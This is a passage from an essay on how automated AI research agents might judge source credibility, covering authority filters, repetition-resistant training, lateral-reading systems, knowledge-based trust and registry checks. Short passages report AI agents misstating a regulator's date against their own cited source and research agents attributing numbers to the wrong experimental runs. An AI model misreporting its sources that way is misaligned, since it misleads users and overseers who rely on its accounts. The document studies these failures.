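When given all ten pages, the models did little better than chance. Choosing pages by authority raised their scores by 13 to 17 points, while choosing them by relevance lowered the scores of four of the five models. The gain would probably be smaller for ordinary questions, because Yao and colleagues picked subjects on which obscure sites may give plausible wrong answers. The models are also small, and stronger ones may handle a bad page better.

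"Authority" in this work mostly means popularity. Yao and colleagues also tested whether models' ratings matched the PageRank of 10,000 websites and the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about each of 22,000 basketball players, films and songs. Neither measure depends on what anyone risked. Every document on a website gets the same score, so an honest annual report and a fraudulent one on the SEC's site would be rated equally. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some official sites have low PageRank because few people link to them. A filter based on such scores can remove junk, but it can't show whether to trust a company's filing or a regulator's objection to it.

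### Training a model to ignore repetition

Filtering doesn't help if a false claim gets through and then appears several times. Schuster and colleagues found that a stranger's claim, if repeated, could outweigh a government agency's, and they trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to resist this. They kept one copy of the model unchanged and trained another on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables. When a table appeared twice, the trained copy had to give the same answer probabilities as the unchanged copy gave when it appeared once. This made up 80% of the training objective. The other 20% rewarded the trained copy for matching the unchanged copy on tables without repetition, so that it would keep its existing preferences.

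The researchers trained the model on examples involving newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with an instruction to consider the credibility of its sources. Repeating a user's table then shifted the model's preference by 7 points, down from 33. Without repetition, its preference for the agency rose from 3 points to 9, so on average it should still slightly favour the agency after seeing the user's table twice. The largest improvement came when a table with no source contradicted the agency. The effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

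Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings. The repeated tables were exact copies, but an automated researcher also has to recognise when differently worded articles share a source. It still has to give credit when two similar articles come from people who investigated separately.

### Software that reads laterally

Another approach is to have software investigate a source as a fact checker would. *ReadProbe* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) describes an early tool that generated five questions about a text, searched the web for each one and summarised the results. Zhang and Pradeep didn't run a controlled test of whether it helped readers.

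TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, ran a larger test in 2025. Its DRAGUN track used 30 news articles. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, describe how they organised the track. In the main task, a system had to write a 250-word report on what a reader should know to judge an article's trustworthiness, citing passages from a fixed collection of 11 million web documents.

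Three assessors researched each article on the open web. They agreed on up to ten questions that a good report should answer, wrote short answers to them, and gave each question 4, 2 or 1 points for importance. An assessor then compared every report with these answers. For example, if a 4-point question has two answers worth 2 points each, a report that gives one fully and the other partly earns 3 points. The final score is the share of all available points that the report earns.

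The reports scored poorly, mostly because they left things out. Eight teams submitted 840 reports. These gave 5.0% of the assessors' answers in full and 7.8% in part, contradicted 0.8%, and didn't address the other 86.4%. An average article had 18 answers, which is a lot to fit into 250 words, and some may not have been in the fixed collection. But Zhang and colleagues believe the systems also missed much that they could have found.

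One entry, described in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026), combined lateral reading with a preference for passages from sites that scored at least 0.7 in a dataset of website ratings. Its reports averaged 0.08 out of 1, and nine of the 30 scored zero. The team used a cheap model and ran out of time to include a planned correction step, so the best systems could probably do much better. The filter would still be a poor choice for finding official records, because it gave a trust score of zero to any site missing from the dataset, such as a small court's website that nobody had rated.

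The scoring rewards knowledge of a publisher's reputation more than knowledge of the official record. For one of the articles, a story in *The Verge* about Epic Games suing Apple, one question gives 4 points for explaining what *The Verge* is, and its answers come from Wikipedia and a website that rates news outlets. Comparing the article with the court complaint would earn no points on this question.

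### Scoring a source by the facts it gets right

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) proposed judging websites by the accuracy of their content. It pointed out that gossip sites often have a high PageRank, while some obscure sites are very accurate.

Their software extracted simple facts from web pages, such as a person's nationality. The method starts by assuming that every source is right 80% of the time. It estimates which facts are true, uses those estimates to recalculate each source's accuracy, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

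Suppose four pages give one nationality for a politician, two pages give another, and there are ten possible wrong answers. A page that is right 80% of the time has a 2% chance of giving any particular wrong answer, so it is 40 times as likely to give the right answer as that wrong one. With a two-page lead, the majority answer is favoured by 40 × 40, or 1,600 to 1. The estimated accuracy of the other two pages then falls, and they count for less on the next fact.

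Dong and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by the extraction software, which were far more common than mistakes on the pages. They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages. A manual check of some of the results supported the method.

This is a serious alternative to looking at costs and penalties, because it measures accuracy directly. It could also score filings, if enough of their facts appeared elsewhere. But the odds of 1,600 to 1 assume that the six pages are independent. If three of the four pages in the majority copied the fourth, only one independent page disagrees with the other two, and the odds become 40 to 1 in favor of the minority. Dong and colleagues noted that detecting copying among billions of sources was still an open problem.

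A source that is accurate on average may also lie when it profits from doing so. The heater company's website may be right about its address, its founding date and the voltage of every model, but wrong about overheating. The method works best for facts that many sources report and nobody gains by falsifying. The results of a new drug trial may come from a single company that wants the drug to look safe, so what the company had to disclose and who checked it matter more in that case.

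### Tools that look up official records

Some recent tools already consult registries. *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments* (2026) describes INSPECT-AI, a tool for people deciding whether to include a clinical trial in an evidence review. A language model extracts the trial's registration number and dates from the published article. The tool then retrieves registration records from ClinicalTrials.gov and the World Health Organization's search portal. If the researchers registered the trial after they began recruiting patients, the tool suggests a concern, which a human reviewer can accept or reject.

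*RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool that compares a trial's registry entry with the article on eleven points and links to the relevant passages in both. Nobody seems to have published a system that weighs registry entries, company filings and court dockets together to decide between conflicting claims.

An agent can also find the right record and misreport it. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an agent wrote that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The agent cited the regulator's page, which gives the date as 3 November. The evaluators could not verify 10% to 20% of agents' claims from the sources cited.

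*Traxia* (2026) proposes a penalty for people who publish through AI agents. Anyone registering an agent on its platform would stake part of their reputation score for as long as the agent existed, and would lose some of it if the registration record was materially inaccurate. Readers would then know that whoever registered the agent had something to lose, even though the agent doesn't. As with other penalties, the effect would depend on how often anyone investigated the records.

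### A drug maker's safety claim, step by step

Suppose a user asks an automated researcher whether a new migraine drug is safe. The manufacturer's website says that in a year-long trial with 1,000 patients, serious side effects were no more common on the drug than on a placebo. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agent should first separate the claim about the trial from the user's broader question. If the drug kills one patient in 1,000 and 500 patients took it in the trial, there is a 61% chance that none of them died from it, and no filing can reveal a danger that the trial was too small to detect.

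The agent gives the narrower claim a 50% chance of being true. The website doesn't change this, because the company would probably say the same thing if the claim were false. The agent then finds the registry entry, which lists 20 patients with serious side effects on the drug and 19 on the placebo. If registry entries support 90 of every 100 true claims of this kind and 30 of every 100 false ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 75%.

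Next, the agent reads the FDA's review, whose authors had each patient's records and reached almost the same totals. Suppose such reviews support 90 of every 100 true claims and 15 of every 100 false ones, a ratio of 6. Multiplying this by the earlier ratio of 3 gives odds of 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

Treating the registry and the review as independent gives too much confidence, because both rely on data that the company collected. A side effect that a doctor in the trial failed to record will be missing from both. If their errors were independent, both would support only 4.5 of every 100 false claims (30% of 15). Suppose they instead both support 12 of every 100 false claims and 84 of every 100 true ones. The combined ratio is then 84/12 = 7, so a claim that started at even odds has an 88% chance of being true when both support it.

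In general, for two documents *A* and *B*,

ratio(*A* and *B*) = ratio(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*, true) / P(*B* | *A*, false).

The last two terms are the chance that *B* supports a true claim and the chance that it supports a false one, given that *A* already supports the claim. Here they are 84/90 and 12/30, so the review multiplies the odds by 2.33 instead of 6.

The agent then finds a journal article by the company's researchers. On its own, such an article might have a ratio of 2. But if these articles always support a claim that the registry and the review both support, this one adds nothing. A study by a hospital that collected its own data would add much more. The last row of the table assumes that the hospital study has a ratio of 4 and that its errors are unrelated to the company's.

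| Evidence so far | Multiplying every ratio | Allowing for shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Company's website | 50% | 50% |
| Registry entry | 75% | 75% |
| FDA review | 95% | 88% |
| Company's journal article | 97% | 88% |
| Independent hospital study | 99% | 97% |

If the review had contradicted the registry entry, the chance that the claim was true would have fallen from 75% to 25%. Of every 120 claims that the registry supports, 90 are true and 30 are false. The review fails to support 6 of the true claims and 18 of the false ones, so only 6 of those 24 claims are true.

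An agent will rarely know how often two kinds of document are wrong together. A reasonable shortcut is to group documents by who collected the underlying data, keep only the best-checked document in each group, and multiply the ratios across groups. Using only the FDA's review for the company's data would give 86%, close to the correct 88%.

The agent should also search the review for trials that the website doesn't mention. If two unpublished trials found more side effects on the drug, the claim about the first trial could still be true, but the answer to the user's question would change.

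### An experiment to test the proposal

The ratios in the example are invented because nobody seems to have measured them. Researchers could measure them by sampling perhaps 3,000 factual claims about drugs, company accounts and consumer products. The claims should be too recent for any language model in the experiment to have learned the answers in training. The researchers would save the documents available when each claim appeared, then wait for better evidence of whether it was true.

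If the researchers used regulators' verdicts to decide which claims are true, a method that trusts regulators would be bound to do well. Independently repeating a product test would be a fairer standard. Claims that have been exposed as false are also an unrepresentative sample, since Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate misstatements normally come to light. The researchers should therefore choose some claims at random and pay for a thorough investigation of each, whether or not anyone has questioned it.

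One statistical model would then predict which claims are true from surface features, such as length, tone, references and whether the author is named. A second would use what the author stood to lose, how often the penalty is enforced, whether someone hostile had checked the claim, and whether disclosure was compulsory. Both would be trained on the same claims and tested on claims from other companies, so that neither could succeed by memorizing a company's record.

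It would also be worth testing a model that combines both kinds of information, and one that uses only each source's past accuracy, as Dong and colleagues suggest.

The main measure would be the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. If the difference between two models' errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across claims, 1,000 test claims would be enough to detect an average improvement of about 0.02. The researchers should report the results separately for claims with no filing behind them, because a method that works only for large companies would be much less useful.

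In a further round, sources would learn what raises the models' ratings. Experimenters can't submit false filings to a real regulator, so this round would need a simulated one. Volunteers acting as sources would receive true and false claims to promote, and would earn $20 whenever a model rated one of their claims as probably true. They could polish the page presenting a claim for free with writing software, or file the claim with the simulated regulator and put down a $100 deposit, which they would lose if an audit found the claim false.

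At an audit rate of 10%, a false filing costs $10 on average, so it is profitable if it wins the $20. At 50%, the average cost rises to $50, so a false filing loses money even if it wins. The researchers would randomly vary the audit rate, whether volunteers had to disclose every test result, and whether a competitor could examine the filing. Real filings often combine a penalty, compulsory disclosure and a check by an opponent, and this design would show how much each contributes. The researchers would retrain the models on the new claims after each round until the results stopped changing.

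The proposal would fail if the costly-engagement model was no more accurate than the surface-feature model before anyone adapted, or if it lost as much accuracy as that model afterwards at realistic audit rates. A mock market can't show how often real regulators check filings, so the researchers would have to get those rates from elsewhere.

### Sources that can't afford a lawyer

Filing a report, suing a company or defending a libel case can be expensive, so an automated researcher that treats such acts as signs of reliability may favour rich sources over accurate ones. In Spence's terms, the cost would separate people by wealth instead of honesty.

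An automated researcher can reduce this bias by using different likelihood ratios for different kinds of source. Suppose large companies file 80% of their true claims and 20% of their false ones, while small patient groups file 10% of their true claims and 2% of their false ones. A filing raises the odds of a company's claim fourfold and of a patient group's claim fivefold. If there is no filing, the odds of the company's claim should fall to a quarter (20/80), but the odds of the group's claim should fall by only about 8% (90/98). A researcher that applied the company's ratio to both would discount the patient group's unfiled claims far too much.

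This doesn't remove all of the company's advantage. It can raise confidence in most of its true claims by filing them, while 90% of the patient group's true claims get no such help. If the two disagree and only the company has filed, the agent will tend to side with the company. Schuster and colleagues also warn that powerful interests can lobby or capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view.

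Exposure to a penalty doesn't have to burden an honest person much. A patient can sign a sworn statement, and a small laboratory can publish its raw test log for a competitor to examine.

### Checking the claim instead of the source

When an agent can check a claim directly, it hardly matters who made it. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, so an anonymous author's proof is as good as a famous professor's, as long as the formal statement means what the author says it means. An agent can also recalculate a percentage or run published code.

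Direct checks often cover only some of the claims in a document. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers by AI research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but the agent's paper attributed them to the wrong source, such as a different run of the experiment. An automatic checker certified 85 claims as traceable to the right source, and human judges agreed on 78 of them (92%). But the checker could certify only 23% of the claims it examined, and treating the rest as false would have been wrong more often than right.

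If no such check is possible, a model can still read an argument and judge whether it is sound, but the evidence on research proposals is discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error was about ten points, so even the 60% may be little better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

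*SoundnessBench* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B. With a standard prompt, the model approved every proposal that experts considered sound, but also 94.6% of the unsound ones, so its approval had a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. With a more aggressive prompt, it approved 74% of the sound proposals and 44% of the unsound ones, for a ratio of 1.7.

These tests measure agreement with experts about proposals, not whether a model can recognise a false statement about a drug or a heater. They may also underestimate what models can do. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that the human judges seemed to have only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. A model that judges arguments badly may judge sources just as badly.

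An automated researcher should check what it can and use costly engagement to decide how far to trust the rest. It should save its most demanding checks for claims that would change its answer and that its sources leave in doubt. It can recalculate a result only if someone has released the data. If a drug company published its anonymised patient records, the researcher could count the serious side effects itself, and would then need to trust only the people who had recorded them.
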